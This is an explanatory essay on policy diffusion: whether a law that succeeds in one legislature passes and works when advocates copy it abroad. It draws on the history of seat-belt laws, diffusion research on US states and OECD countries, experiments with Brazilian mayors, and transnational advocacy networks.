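# Does a law that succeeds in one legislature succeed when advocates copy it abroad?

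## What advocates assume when they copy a law from elsewhere

Policy diffusion happens when one government's policy choices influence the later choices of others. Political scientists have studied it since the first half of the twentieth century, first among US states and later among countries. It interests campaigners because those who win a law in one place, such as a smoking ban or a safety duty on AI developers, often take the same bill, evidence and campaign methods to the next legislature. They expect the law to pass there too and do the same good.

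Advocates' expectations about a copied law's adoption, implementation and effect are separate. Adoption is the formal passing of a law or rule. Implementation is what officials and regulated firms do once the law has passed. Effect is the change the law causes, such as fewer road deaths. A government can adopt a law and barely implement it. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012), a survey of the research, reports that countries that trade heavily with partners where workers have strong rights tend to strengthen their own workers' rights, but more in their statutes than in practice.

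When advocates copy a success, three things may transfer: the campaign method (the coalition, arguments and tactics), the law's adoption, and its effect. Each can transfer without the others. A campaign can copy a winning method and lose, a legislature can pass the copied law after a quite different campaign, and the law can then change nothing.

### The argument in four claims

Advocates rarely set out their reasoning in full. Spelled out, it rests on four claims:

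- The first law succeeded, and other causes do not explain the improvement that followed it.
- Showing this success moves other governments to adopt the law.
- The copied text keeps the parts that made the original work.
- The copy has the same effect in its new place.

A copied law can pass even if the original didn't work, because governments have other reasons to follow one another. But then the original is no reason to expect the copy to bring any benefit.

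Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, distinguishes three kinds of success: achieving a policy's stated goal, carrying the policy out, and winning political support. Legislators may look for a different kind from the one that advocates offer. When the Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino put a burqa ban to a popular vote, 65.4 per cent of voters approved it, and politicians in other cantons, having learned that the ban was popular, quickly proposed the same. Yet almost the only people who wear burqas in Ticino are rich tourists, as Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) point out in *Policy Diffusion*.

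Copying a law's text can also introduce errors. Venezuela once copied Mexico's blacklist of foreign tax havens so literally that the Venezuelan law referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. The law also blacklisted Venezuela itself, because Venezuela was on Mexico's list.

### Why governments follow one another

Researchers usually sort the reasons under four headings: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

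Learning means adopting a policy because its results elsewhere changed the adopter's beliefs. Italy's ban on smoking in bars and restaurants went smoothly, which surprised the Swiss, who did not think Italians were especially respectful of rules. A leading Swiss newspaper concluded that a ban should work easily in Switzerland too. If governments are learning, they adopt a policy more readily after good results elsewhere and hold back after bad ones.

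Competition means adopting a policy to avoid losing business, residents or revenue to another jurisdiction. Gilardi's survey gives the example of investment treaties, which promise legal protection to foreign investors. A country that sells coffee to Europe is more likely to sign one after other countries that sell coffee to Europe have signed, but signatures by countries that sell steel to North America make no difference. Competing governments therefore follow their rivals, wherever they are. Competition need not lower standards. After California tightened its rules on car emissions in the 1970s, manufacturers met them to keep selling there, and having paid for the change, they had a reason to want the same rules elsewhere.

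Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar governments have it, whatever its results. The standard example is inviting international observers to elections. By 2006 observers attended more than 80 per cent of elections in countries that were not yet settled democracies. Some of the governments that invited them had no intention of becoming democratic, but refusing would have suggested as much. As a policy spreads this way, supporters no longer have to show that it is needed, and opponents have to explain why their country should be the exception.

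Coercion means adopting a policy under pressure from a more powerful government or body. Countries that wanted to join the European Union had to adopt its legislation first. Adoption under coercion depends on how strong the pressure is, and the EU's conditions lost much of their force after the 2004 enlargement, when candidates such as Serbia and Turkey decided that complying would do them too much harm at home. Gilardi and Wasserfallen exclude coercion from diffusion because, they argue, a government under orders is not really responding to a peer's choice.

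These signs are clearer in theory than in the published research. Gilardi's 2016 article draws on a review of more than 100 diffusion studies, in which researchers used geographic closeness to measure learning ten times, emulation eleven times and competition three times. Researchers who find that states follow their neighbours therefore learn little about why. Advocates need to know why, because a careful evaluation will not sway legislators who mainly want to know who else has adopted the law.

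### Galton's problem

Two legislatures may pass similar laws without ever having looked at each other's. Scholars call the difficulty of telling copying from independent adoption Galton's problem, after the British statistician Francis Galton. In 1889 Galton commented on a paper that compared marriage and descent customs across many peoples. He objected that some of them might have taken their customs from a common source and so be "duplicate copies of the same original". Counting them as independent cases would overstate the evidence.

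Similar laws can also arise without copying, because governments face the same problem at the same time or because the same kind of party holds office in both places. Every rich country acquired millions of cars, and then thousands of road deaths, within the same few decades. These countries would have passed a wave of traffic laws even if none had copied another.

Statisticians try to separate influence between governments from independent responses to similar conditions. They test whether a government's choices track those of particular others (neighbours, trade rivals, countries with the same religion) after allowing for its own circumstances and for shocks that hit everyone. If they fail to measure a shock that several countries share, its effects look just like influence. Other researchers search the documents for direct evidence of copying, and Venezuela's mention of the Mexican legislature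 is about as direct as such evidence can be.

### Seat belts, from Victoria to Westminster

Compulsory seat belts involve all four claims. In 1969 a road safety committee of the parliament of Victoria, an Australian state, decided that publicity alone would leave many people unbelted and recommended compulsion within two years. Wright (2010), in *Buckled to the history of seatbelts*, dates the start of the law to 22 December 1970 and, like most accounts, calls it the world's first. D. C. Andreassend, chief engineer of Victoria's road safety authority, understood that Malawi had acted earlier. In a 1972 paper, reprinted in McLean (1973), *Compulsory Wearing of Seat Belts*, Andreassend claimed only that Victoria's law was the first of its kind in the motorised world.

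Road deaths in Victoria were 14 per cent lower in the first five months of 1971 than a year before, and one doctor invited colleagues to credit the law. J. C. Lane replied, in a letter that McLean also reprinted, that deaths had fallen by 30 per cent in South Australia, which had no such law. Andreassend found that the number of car occupants killed or injured in Victoria fell by 18.2 per cent in the first half of 1971, against 5.7 per cent for other road users. This was a better comparison because most other changes that year, such as weather and traffic, should have affected both groups. By 1973 McLean put the reduction in occupant deaths in Victoria and New South Wales at about 20 per cent. Within Victoria it was 25 per cent in metropolitan areas and only 6 per cent in rural ones.

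Other governments did not wait for this evidence. The other Australian states followed within 14 months, according to *Reduction in road fatalities and injuries after legislation* (1979), so they acted before March 1972, when Andreassend was still calling any conclusion tentative. In June 1973, the European Conference of Ministers of Transport called for compulsory seat belt use in a joint resolution, and its *Resolution No. 38 Concerning Seat Belts* (1978) counts 14 member countries that had acted on it. The joint resolution is a common source of the kind Galton had in mind, so the count does not show that each of the 14 governments studied the results from Melbourne.

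Britain still had no law requiring people to wear seat belts in 1981, when its Parliament debated what the foreign figures showed. On 11 June, Lord Nugent of Guildford told the House of Lords that compulsion would raise belt-wearing from about 30 per cent to 80 or 90 per cent (Hansard, 1981). Government researchers expected wearing at that level to save 600 to 700 lives a year. The forecast for wearing assumed that a law would have the same effect in Britain as in Australia and New Zealand, whose people "might be thought to have a similar mentality to ourselves".

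John Adams, a geographer at University College London, took the other side. He had compared road deaths in 18 countries and found that they fell almost everywhere after the 1973 oil crisis, but fell further in the countries without belt laws. Adams suggested that belted drivers feel safer and take more risks. Ivan Lawrence, the leading opponent of compulsion in the House of Commons, now relied on these results, having complained in Hansard (1980) that supporters of compulsion never relied on results from abroad. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), of which Nugent was president, wrote to every MP that Adams's thesis "remains unproven"; Adams (2009) reproduces the letter in *Seat belts*. Supporters of compulsion also objected that some of the comparisons used years before the law in question took effect.

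Adams adds in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report* that the transport department had commissioned its own study of eight European countries, which found no detectable change in road death rates, and that the department did not publish it during the debate. Adams was a party to the dispute, but the foreign figures were hard to interpret. New Zealand's road deaths had risen after its law, but the law covered only newer cars, and a minister told the Lords that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by nearly 10 per cent in those cars and by 2 per cent in the others. In West Germany deaths barely changed, from 21,486 to 21,190, while car mileage rose by a tenth.

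The Commons kept the clause by 221 votes to 144 on 28 July (Hansard, 1981). Foreign evidence probably changed few of those votes. Roger Moate, a Conservative supporter, said that Australian figures had convinced him eight to ten years earlier, then argued that Britain was "becoming the odd man out in the Western world". Norman Fowler, the transport secretary, accepted that well-enforced laws abroad had worked, but voted against the clause because of its effects on liberty and on relations between police and public.

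MPs had backed compulsory seat belts by large majorities several times before 1981. RoSPA's *Seat Belts* lists the bills that failed between 1973 and 1980, most of them for lack of time or on procedure. Ministers withdrew one because only 99 MPs would attend and the rules required 100. The 1981 attempt succeeded because Nugent attached the clause to a government bill, which a lone opponent could not block. Victoria had not needed this tactic because its government acted on a committee report within about 15 months. Britain therefore adopted compulsion as Victoria had, but through a different campaign method.

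It was not clear which parts of the Australian law produced its results. McLean, writing in North Carolina, warned that the state should not expect the same results unless its law required front-seat occupants to wear lap and shoulder belts, as Australia's did, because nobody had shown that a lap belt alone reduced injuries to people who stayed inside the car. Dutch researchers later found the two types equally effective, so the point stayed in dispute. The European ministers concluded that compulsory belt use won wide compliance only where police enforced it and fined offenders quickly. Fowler drew the same lesson, contrasting strict Australia and New Zealand with laxer Canada, France, Ireland and Norway. But France had fined 136,657 people in 1976, so the contrast was less clear than Fowler suggested.

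Britain's law came into force on 31 January 1983 for a three-year trial. PACTS, a parliamentary road safety council, reports that 90 per cent of drivers and front-seat passengers were soon wearing belts, as Nugent had forecast. *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986) estimated the law's effect by modelling monthly casualty figures from before and after it. According to Commercial Motor's *Trial Goes Full Circle*, the study found that deaths and serious injuries fell by 23 per cent among car drivers, while the changes among pedestrians (down half a per cent) and cyclists (up five per cent) were small enough to be chance. These results count against the idea that belted drivers became much more dangerous to others.

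Adams's *Myth Inflation* reports that in October 1985 the transport department claimed the seat-belt law was saving 200 lives a year, about a third of what Nugent had promised, even though belt wearing had risen as predicted. Fowler had given a likely reason before the vote. In New South Wales, the 20 to 25 per cent of drivers who still didn't wear belts accounted for 80 per cent of front-seat deaths, so the people who ignore a belt law are the ones most likely to crash. RoSPA's figure of 50,000 lives saved in 20 years is far larger, but it seems to count everyone saved by a belt, including those who would have worn one without a law. Parliament made the law permanent in 1986.

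### Why most of the evidence comes from US states

Americans began this research because they thought of their states as laboratories, where one legislature could try a policy and the rest could adopt it if it worked. Scholars who compared whole countries long treated borrowing as a nuisance to correct for, and studied it in its own right only much later. States are also easier to study. The fifty legislatures share a federal constitution, the same two main parties and a common language, and they collect broadly similar statistics, so researchers can hold a great deal constant when they study how one state's choice affects another's.

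Little of that holds across national borders. Courts differ, and reading another country's statute doesn't show how a court at home will treat a copy. In September 1977 the Swiss Federal Court annulled the duty to wear seat belts because the government had introduced it on unsound legal grounds, a risk that Victoria's statute could not have revealed. Parliaments also differ, as the British bills showed. Countries usually have no common political party to carry ideas between their capitals, and their officials often have no shared language in which to read each other's evaluations. A pattern that holds between Ohio and Michigan may therefore be weaker between Italy and Switzerland. The first Swiss canton to follow Italy's smoking ban was Ticino, where people speak Italian.

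## Does evidence that a law worked persuade other governments?

Advocates usually cite figures when they take a law to a new legislature, as Lord Nugent did in the seat-belt debate. Political scientists test whether such figures matter by checking whether governments copy successful laws more often than unsuccessful ones. They have found that success elsewhere sways some governments but not others. In the United States, party control is now a better predictor of where a law will spread than the other factors they have compared.

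### How researchers look for learning

Most studies use a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a government without a law will adopt it in a given year. The researcher follows each state from the year the law first appears anywhere until the state adopts it. If three of 48 states adopt a law in its first year and five of the remaining 45 adopt it in the next, the hazard in the second year is about 11 per cent. The researcher then tests what raises or lowers that chance, such as the state's income, the party in office or the number of neighbours that already have the law.

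Researchers also study who copies whom with the directed dyad, a design that began in research on wars. Each observation pairs one government, the possible copier, with another, the possible model, in a particular year. Every pair appears twice, so each government takes both roles. The researcher records a 1 if the possible copier did what the possible model had already done, and a 0 if not.

Gilardi and Füglister (2008), in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*, illustrate this with invented data on Swiss cantons. In 2001 Geneva and Bern have policy 2, while Zurich and Schwyz have policy 1. In 2002 Zurich switches to policy 2. It now matches Geneva and Bern, so those two pairs each get a 1, and Zurich–Schwyz gets a 0. These scores can't establish whether Zurich looked at Geneva, Bern or neither. Researchers therefore look for patterns across thousands of pairs, such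 as whether governments match those whose policies had good results more often than those whose policies had bad ones.

### Copying success in children's health insurance

The political scientist Craig Volden brought the directed dyad into diffusion research. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) applied it to the Children's Health Insurance Program, through which the US federal government has helped states insure children in low-income families since 1997. Each state designed its own version, choosing, for example, whether to run the programme as part of Medicaid (public health insurance for the poor), how much a family could earn and still qualify, and whether parents paid part of each bill. For 1998 to 2001, Volden recorded when one state changed its design to match another's.

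States more often copied programmes that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance than programmes that had not. Success mattered more when a change lowered costs than when it raised them, and more when a legislature made the change than when an administrative agency did. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just neighbouring states.

The programme has become a stock example of learning. The Center for the Study of Federalism, in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), uses it to show how a state's success can drive a policy's spread. But the conditions favoured learning. The states were running versions of the same programme, the federal government paid most of the cost, and everyone could judge success by the number of children still without insurance. Legislators were also deciding how to run a programme they already had,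 whereas advocates who take a law abroad usually have to persuade a government to start one.

In *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, Boehmke (2009) used algebra and simulated data to show that the design can also make independent adoption look like copying. Any government that adopts later appears to follow the early adopters, even if it acts independently. If rich states happen to adopt first, it will look as if states prefer to copy rich states. Boehmke recommends leaving out pairs in which the possible model has not yet adopted anything. Those pairs can only produce a 0, so including them makes the early adopters look more attractive as models. Volden's study came out before this warning, and its main result would be too strong if the early adopters were also the successful ones.

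The design has another weakness that is harder to remove. Desmarais and colleagues (2014) observe that it assumes every state that has adopted a policy can influence every other state. But a legislator in Vermont may never have heard of a law in Arizona.

### Unemployment benefits in 18 countries

In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (2010), Gilardi examined the question across national borders by studying cuts to unemployment benefits in 18 rich member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Gilardi measured the cuts by the replacement rate, the share of a worker's salary that unemployment insurance pays after a job loss. The rate had fallen from its peak in 15 of the 18 countries, but cuts were unpopular. In a 1996 survey of 13 OECD countries, only 22.5 per cent of people, on average, wanted the state to spend less on these benefits.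 A government considering a cut therefore had reason to look at whether unemployment fell after other governments made cuts, and whether voters punished those governments.

Gilardi coded a pair of countries as 1 when the first cut its replacement rate and the second had done so during its latest completed electoral term. Following Boehmke's advice, Gilardi limited the main analysis to pairs in which the second country had made a cut, which left 3,332 observations. For each one, Gilardi measured the change in the second country's unemployment over that term and the change in the vote for the party leading its government.

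On average, governments were no more likely to copy a cut if unemployment had fallen after it, or if the government that made it had done well at the polls. Gilardi found effects after allowing them to differ by party. Where left-wing parties held every cabinet post, falling rather than rising unemployment in the country that had made the cut raised the probability of imitation by about 7 percentage points. Where right-wing parties held every post, good unemployment figures did not encourage imitation, but the probability was about 4 points higher if the government that had made the cut had gained rather than lost electorally.

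Good election results abroad even seemed to put left-wing governments off. Gilardi suspects this was because the signals often conflicted. Only 18.7 per cent of observations combined falling unemployment with a gain in votes, so most examples gave a government some reason to copy and some reason not to, and left and right attended to different parts of the record. If unemployment had fallen in the model country, left-wing and right-wing governments were equally likely to copy the cut. If it had risen, right-wing governments still copied the cut, even though it appeared to have failed at its main purpose, and left-wing governments were about 14 percentage points less likely than them to do so.

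The 3,332 observations come from only 18 countries, and each decision to cut benefits appears in many pairs. Gilardi's statistical model accounts for some of this overlap, but perhaps not all. The results for the left also weakened when Gilardi counted only cuts of more than 0.75 points. The difference between left and right governments in their response to unemployment could then have been chance, but the difference in their response to elections held up.

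A more basic problem with treating this as a test of evidence is that Gilardi measured how governments responded to the visible trend in unemployment. Unemployment can fall after a benefit cut for many reasons, just as Victoria's road deaths fell in 1971 partly for reasons unrelated to seat belts. The study therefore cannot show whether governments would have responded differently to a careful evaluation.

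### Why the same figures convince one legislator and not another

Legislators can read the same evaluation, reason perfectly and still disagree. Gilardi explains this with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. A legislator starts with a best guess about a law's effect and some degree of confidence in it. New evidence moves the guess towards the measured effect, by more if the evidence is precise and by less if the legislator was already confident.

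Suppose three legislators read an evaluation that estimates a law's effect at +2, on a scale where positive numbers are good, with a standard error of 1. The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. In the table, a standard deviation measures how unsure each legislator was before reading the evaluation.

| Legislator | Best guess before | Standard deviation before | Best guess after |
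|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Supporter | +3 | 1 | +2.5 |
| Undecided | 0 | 3 | +1.8 |

Each new guess is a weighted average of the old guess and the evidence, and each weight is 1 divided by the square of the uncertainty. The opponent's belief and the evidence both have a weight of 1, so the opponent ends halfway between −4 and +2, at −1. The supporter ends halfway between +3 and +2, at +2.5. The undecided legislator's belief has a weight of 1/9, so the new guess is (0 × 1/9 + 2 × 1) ÷ (1/9 + 1), which is +1.8.

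The opponent moved furthest, by three points, but still thinks the law is harmful. The supporter would have voted for it anyway and is now slightly less keen. Only the undecided legislator has a new reason to vote yes. Advocates would need more precise evidence to win over the opponent. An evaluation with the same result but half the standard error would have four times the weight and would raise the opponent's estimate to +0.8.

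This fits the left-wing governments in Gilardi's study if they doubted that benefit cuts reduce unemployment but were not certain. Nobody had measured what the governments believed beforehand, so Gilardi could not check this and had to assume that their beliefs followed party.

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) attribute disagreement between governments to differences in values. All governments in the model start with the same beliefs about how well a policy works, but each cares about both the policy's results and how close it comes to the government's ideology. Suppose a law's results are worth +2 to any government. A moderate government that rates the law −1 on ideology will adopt it, but a hostile government that rates it −5 will refuse, however much it trusts the evidence. A government that rates the law +5 on ideology will adopt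 it even if the results are worth −2. Evidence therefore changes the decision only for governments with moderate ideological views of the law.

Campaigners can eventually use more evidence to persuade an opponent who doubts that a law works, but not one who accepts that it works and objects to it anyway. Norman Fowler was close to being the second kind of opponent when Parliament voted on seat belts.

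Volden, Ting and Carpenter also found that Galton's problem affects the study of learning. In their model, governments that learn only from their own experiments can produce patterns of adoption similar to those of governments that learn from each other's. If every government tries a policy, keeps it when it works and drops it when it doesn't, effective policies will become common without anyone looking abroad. The spread of successful laws is therefore weak evidence of learning across borders. Gilardi's analysis answers part of this objection because it allowed for each country's own unemployment rate and earlier cuts.

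### Party control in the American states

Volden and Gilardi each followed a single policy. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) fitted a hazard model to 602 state policies from the 1950s to the 2010s, ranging from bicycle helmet laws to voter identification rules. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, they identified the third of other states most similar to it, measuring similarity separately by distance, population and economy, presidential vote, and party control of the state government. They then tested whether more of these similar states had adopted the policy than would be expected by chance.

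If 16 states have a policy, for instance, about five of the 15 states nearest to any given state would have it by chance. If five do, DellaVigna and Kim's measure is 0.01, which means no clustering. If ten do, the measure is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1.

From the 1950s to the 1990s, a state was most likely to adopt a policy if nearby states already had it, and party control did not predict adoption consistently. Since 2000, party control has become the strongest predictor for states where one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature. In the 2010s, a typical state had about a 5 per cent chance of adopting a given policy in a given year. DellaVigna and Kim's estimates imply that a 5 per cent chance would rise to about 9 per cent if the policy were strongly clustered in states under the same party, and to a little over 7 per cent if it were strongly clustered in nearby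 states.

When the federal government launched Medicaid in 1966, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. That had changed by 2014, when the federal government offered to pay the whole cost of extending Medicaid to more adults for the first few years, and 90 per cent afterwards. Most Democratic states accepted, but many Republican states delayed or refused, although a larger share of their people stood to benefit.

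Voters in Republican and Democratic states may want different policies. To test this, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views to the model, along with migration between states as a rough proxy for the flow of information. Distance and economic similarity then became much weaker predictors, but the coefficient on party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They conclude that parties, rather than voters, are probably driving the pattern.

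DellaVigna and Kim also sorted most of the 53 policies that economists had evaluated by whether the published studies found a benefit. In the 2000s and 2010s, party control predicted the spread of 19 effective policies about as strongly as that of 18 ineffective ones, with coefficients of 0.59 and 0.62. If evidence of success could override party loyalty, party control should have mattered less for the effective policies.

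That comparison does not show whether effective policies reached more states than ineffective ones, and many legislatures had acted before economists published anything. DellaVigna and Kim say they cannot judge the general role of effectiveness because they do not know the effects of most of the 602 policies.

They also warn that most of their results are not causal, because a lobbyist active in several states, for example, could produce the same pattern. They have stronger evidence on party control, from comparing states before and after one party took over the whole state government. Between 1990 and 2020, a takeover raised the yearly chance of adopting policies that leaned toward that party, relative to policies that leaned toward the other, by about 2 percentage points. It had no such effect between 1950 and 1989. If a bill becomes associated with one party, as happened with Medicaid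 and can happen with AI bills, its success in that party's states may therefore persuade few legislators in the other's.

### What happened when researchers supplied the evidence

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. The experiments in *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* gave US municipal officials short descriptions of other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures and offered them the chance to learn more. Officials whose ideology inclined them against a policy were less willing to learn about it. Stressing that the policy had succeeded, or that members of the official's own party had adopted it elsewhere, could overcome that reluctance. Officials inclined to support a policy were less willing to learn from cities run by the other party. These experiments measured officials' interest in learning about a policy,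 not whether they would vote for it.

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied whether research changes policy itself. They worked with the National Confederation of Municipalities, an association of Brazilian local governments. Brazilian mayors are directly elected and make many decisions alone, so a mayor who changes their mind can often change the policy.

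Their first experiment examined the beliefs of 764 officials, most of them mayors. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would help children in their own town. The researchers then offered the results of a randomised trial from Jamaica, Colombia or the United States, and asked what the official would pay to see them. Officials paid from an allowance of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The average offer was worth about $36, and officials offered more for larger trials.

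Officials who saw a result moved their estimates part of the way towards it, as Bayes's rule says they should, although about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. On average, officials did not favour results that confirmed their existing views. They gave trials from poorer countries no more weight than trials from the United States. This should encourage anyone who presents foreign evidence to governments, but it may also mean that officials did not think hard enough about whether a foreign result would hold in Brazil.

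In the second experiment the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters increase tax payment. When the researchers surveyed local officials 15 to 24 months later, 32 per cent of those in the comparison group said their municipality was sending such letters. Attending the session raised the share by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was roughly 4 points.

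Mayors who could not run again because of term limits were about as likely to adopt the letters as mayors who faced re-election, so electoral advantage probably does not explain the result. Hjort and colleagues also consider whether the session simply told some mayors that reminder letters existed, or reminded them that tax collection mattered. But a third of the comparison group already used the letters, and the session did not increase the use of another common policy, financial incentives for paying tax.

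Research can therefore change what governments do, and the Brazilian trial is better evidence for this than any study of adoption patterns. But the conditions were about as easy as they could be. Reminder letters cost little, a mayor can introduce them without a long fight, and the mayors heard about the research from an organisation they trusted. A seat-belt law needs a majority in parliament, and a safety duty on a powerful industry also has to survive that industry's lobbying. Hjort and colleagues leave open whether information would have the same effect on expensive or difficult policies.

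The trial raises the question of why mayors had not already looked up the research if they value it and act on it. Finding and judging studies takes time that mayors may not have, and advocates who do this work for legislators may be useful for that reason alone.

### Laws copied before the results are in

Governments often copy a law before anyone can know whether it works. *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (Shipan and Volden, 2021) describes how stay-at-home orders spread in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. California issued the first statewide order in March 2020. By 2 April, 38 states had statewide orders, local officials had issued orders in seven more, and only five states had none. Most experts expected the orders to slow infection, but they had little evidence of how well the orders would work, what form they should take or how much economic damage they would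 do.

Mask mandates spread more slowly, which gave states time to watch one another. Few states had a mandate in April, and Ohio quickly withdrew its mandate when residents objected. Evidence then accumulated, including an estimate that mandates in 15 states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had refused to impose a mandate and had stopped local governments from imposing theirs, but he partly reversed course in the summer. By August most states had a mandate.

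Shipan and Volden take this as an example of states learning from each other's experiments, but politics may also have played a part. In June, leading Republicans such as Mitch McConnell, then the Senate majority leader, began to urge people more strongly to wear masks. Republican governors received new evidence and political cover at about the same time. Either could have overcome ideological reluctance, so we cannot tell from the timing of the mandates which one moved the governors.

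Copying early is sometimes justified. A state that waited in March 2020 for proof that a measure worked would have got it only after the hospitals had filled. Most laws are less urgent, and for those an early copier, like the Australian states that followed Victoria on seat belts, gives up the main benefit of letting another state go first, which is seeing the results. American states may now be leaving less time for those results, some of which take years to appear. DellaVigna and Kim found that a state's average chance of adopting a policy in a given year rose from about 3 per cent in the 1970s to 5 per cent in the 2010s.

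Advocates sometimes cite a long list of adopters as proof that a law works. If most of those governments acted before any results existed, the list shows only that the law was easy to pass. Shipan and Volden count a policy as good if its benefits exceed its costs, it achieves its goals, or it follows best practice. They argue that policies that are good by these standards often fail to spread, and that bad ones can spread widely.

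### The laws that never spread

Researchers learn about diffusion mainly from laws that many governments adopted, such as smoking bans. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Diffusion and the Pro-Innovation Bias*, cite a review of research on 23 state policies, which had spread to just over 29 states on average. Researchers who study only such policies cannot tell what distinguishes them from policies that did not spread.

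Karch and colleagues measured the distortion using interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that any state may join. Compacts suit this purpose because researchers can list all of them, including the failures. Of the 43 national compacts, eight had at least 41 members and 20 had ten or fewer. All 50 states joined the original compact on juveniles, while only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska joined one on insurance receivership. Five compacts had a single member, so they never took effect. Karch and colleagues estimated what predicts joining, first for the 19 compacts with at least 20 members and then for all 43.

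Karch and colleagues' estimates for the popular compacts differed a good deal from those for all 43. Among the popular compacts, the influence of neighbouring states was more than twice as large, and the influence of a compact's complexity was more than four times as large. Estimates of other influences were too low in the popular sample. The number of states that had already joined mattered almost twice as much when the failures were included. The involvement of professional associations and interest groups had a clear positive effect among all 43 compacts but no visible effect among the popular ones.

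The result for interest groups is encouraging for advocates because it suggests that measures with organised support are more likely to spread. Karch and colleagues treat the number of earlier adopters as a sign of learning, but it could equally be a sign of emulation. Compacts also differ from ordinary laws because each member benefits more when more states join, as with an agreement to help one another in emergencies.

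The same problem affects the other studies to different degrees. DellaVigna and Kim excluded policies adopted by fewer than five states from their hazard model. Their results therefore describe how policies spread when at least five states adopt them, and offer less evidence about why other policies don't spread that far.

Researchers have recently paid more attention to laws that fail. *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy* (Matthews and Boehmke, 2026), a review of 25 years of articles in one journal, describes work by Volden from 2016 showing that states abandon laws that have failed elsewhere, especially when the states are ideologically similar. An advocate who promotes a weak copy of a law can therefore damage the original. The review also cites evidence that policymakers look for models in states whose administrations are about as capable as their own, and that lawmakers learn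 practical lessons about how to design a law and what can go wrong in carrying it out. However, 30 of the 79 articles reviewed studied adoption without measuring any influence between governments.

Every compact that Karch and colleagues studied had at least one member. A bill that failed in every legislature where advocates introduced it has no adoption date, so it would appear in neither their data nor DellaVigna and Kim's.

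## Advocacy networks that work across borders

Diffusion studies rarely include the campaigners who carry laws abroad, or include them only as a single variable, such as the interest-group support that helped interstate compacts spread. International relations scholars have studied these campaigners directly, mostly through histories of particular campaigns. These histories suggest that foreign allies help most when a campaign already has determined supporters at home.

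The usual name for these alliances, transnational advocacy networks, comes from Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). These networks consist of activists, experts, funders and officials in several countries who work together for a shared cause and constantly exchange information and help. Members may include churches, trade unions, journalists and sympathetic members of parliament.

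Members of an advocacy network share a principle, such as the belief that governments must not torture people, whereas companies that lobby together in several countries share a financial interest. Scientists who study the same problem share methods and beliefs about cause and effect, but may disagree about what governments ought to do. An international organisation such as the World Health Organization (WHO) has governments as its members and a permanent staff, some of whom may also belong to a network. In practice these groups overlap. The health campaigners who pressed for the WHO's tobacco treaty relied on scientists and worked closely with WHO officials.

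### The boomerang

Networks have little power of their own, so they borrow it. Keck and Sikkink called the commonest way of doing this the boomerang, because a demand leaves the country and comes back with more force. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes the pattern as local, then international, then local again:

1. A government ignores or suppresses a group of its own citizens.
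2. The group sends information to allies abroad and asks for help.
3. The allies press their own governments, or an international body, to act.
4. Those governments or bodies press the first government, for example by cutting aid.

After the Argentine military seized power in 1976, it kidnapped and secretly killed thousands of people. Argentine courts and newspapers gave the victims' relatives little help, so the relatives and local human rights groups passed names and testimony to Amnesty International, exiles and members of the US Congress. The United States cut military aid in 1977. The next year it held up financing for a large export deal, and the Argentine government agreed to admit the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which visited in 1979. By then disappearances had fallen sharply. The military had also largely destroyed the armed groups it was fighting, so foreign pressure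 probably explains only part of the fall.

The pattern did not develop in Mexico in 1968. That October, soldiers shot student protesters in Mexico City ten days before the Olympic Games opened there, and foreign governments barely reacted. Keck and Sikkink argue that this was because hardly anyone abroad was yet organised to collect testimony, take it to foreign legislatures and dispute the official account.

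They give three conditions for success. First, networks do best on issues where someone is physically harming vulnerable or innocent people and campaigners can trace the harm to its cause in a few steps, or where the law denies people equal opportunity. Second, the network must be dense, with many active members who regularly exchange reliable information. Third, the target must be vulnerable, either because it depends on aid or trade or because its leaders care what other governments think of them. A powerful government that is indifferent to its reputation can ignore pressure from abroad.

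Most advocates who take a law abroad work in democracies, where local groups can approach legislators directly. Sikkink's *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* considers how open the national government and international bodies are to activists. The boomerang suits a country where the government is closed to activists but international bodies are open. Where both are open, activists usually concentrate on national politics and turn to international bodies when they need extra pressure.

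Campaigns can also begin abroad. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes international groups that meet an obstacle in international policymaking, start a campaign and then recruit local activists to it. Local people can hold a campaign to account more easily if they asked for it, so these campaigns have a weaker claim to speak for them. The same doubt may apply to groups that arrive with a ready-made proposal, as ControlAI does when it takes its campaign on the dangers of advanced AI to new countries.

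### How a norm spreads

The boomerang explains how one government comes under pressure. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) tried to explain how a norm spreads through most of the world. A norm is a shared belief about how a certain kind of actor ought to behave, such as the belief that democracies should let women vote. Finnemore and Sikkink divide its spread into three stages.

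| Stage | Who promotes the norm | Why governments accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Committed individuals and their organisations | Campaigners persuade them |
| Cascade | Governments that have accepted it, international bodies, advocacy networks | They want legitimacy, acceptance and esteem |
| Internalisation | Professions and officials | Habit; few people still debate it |

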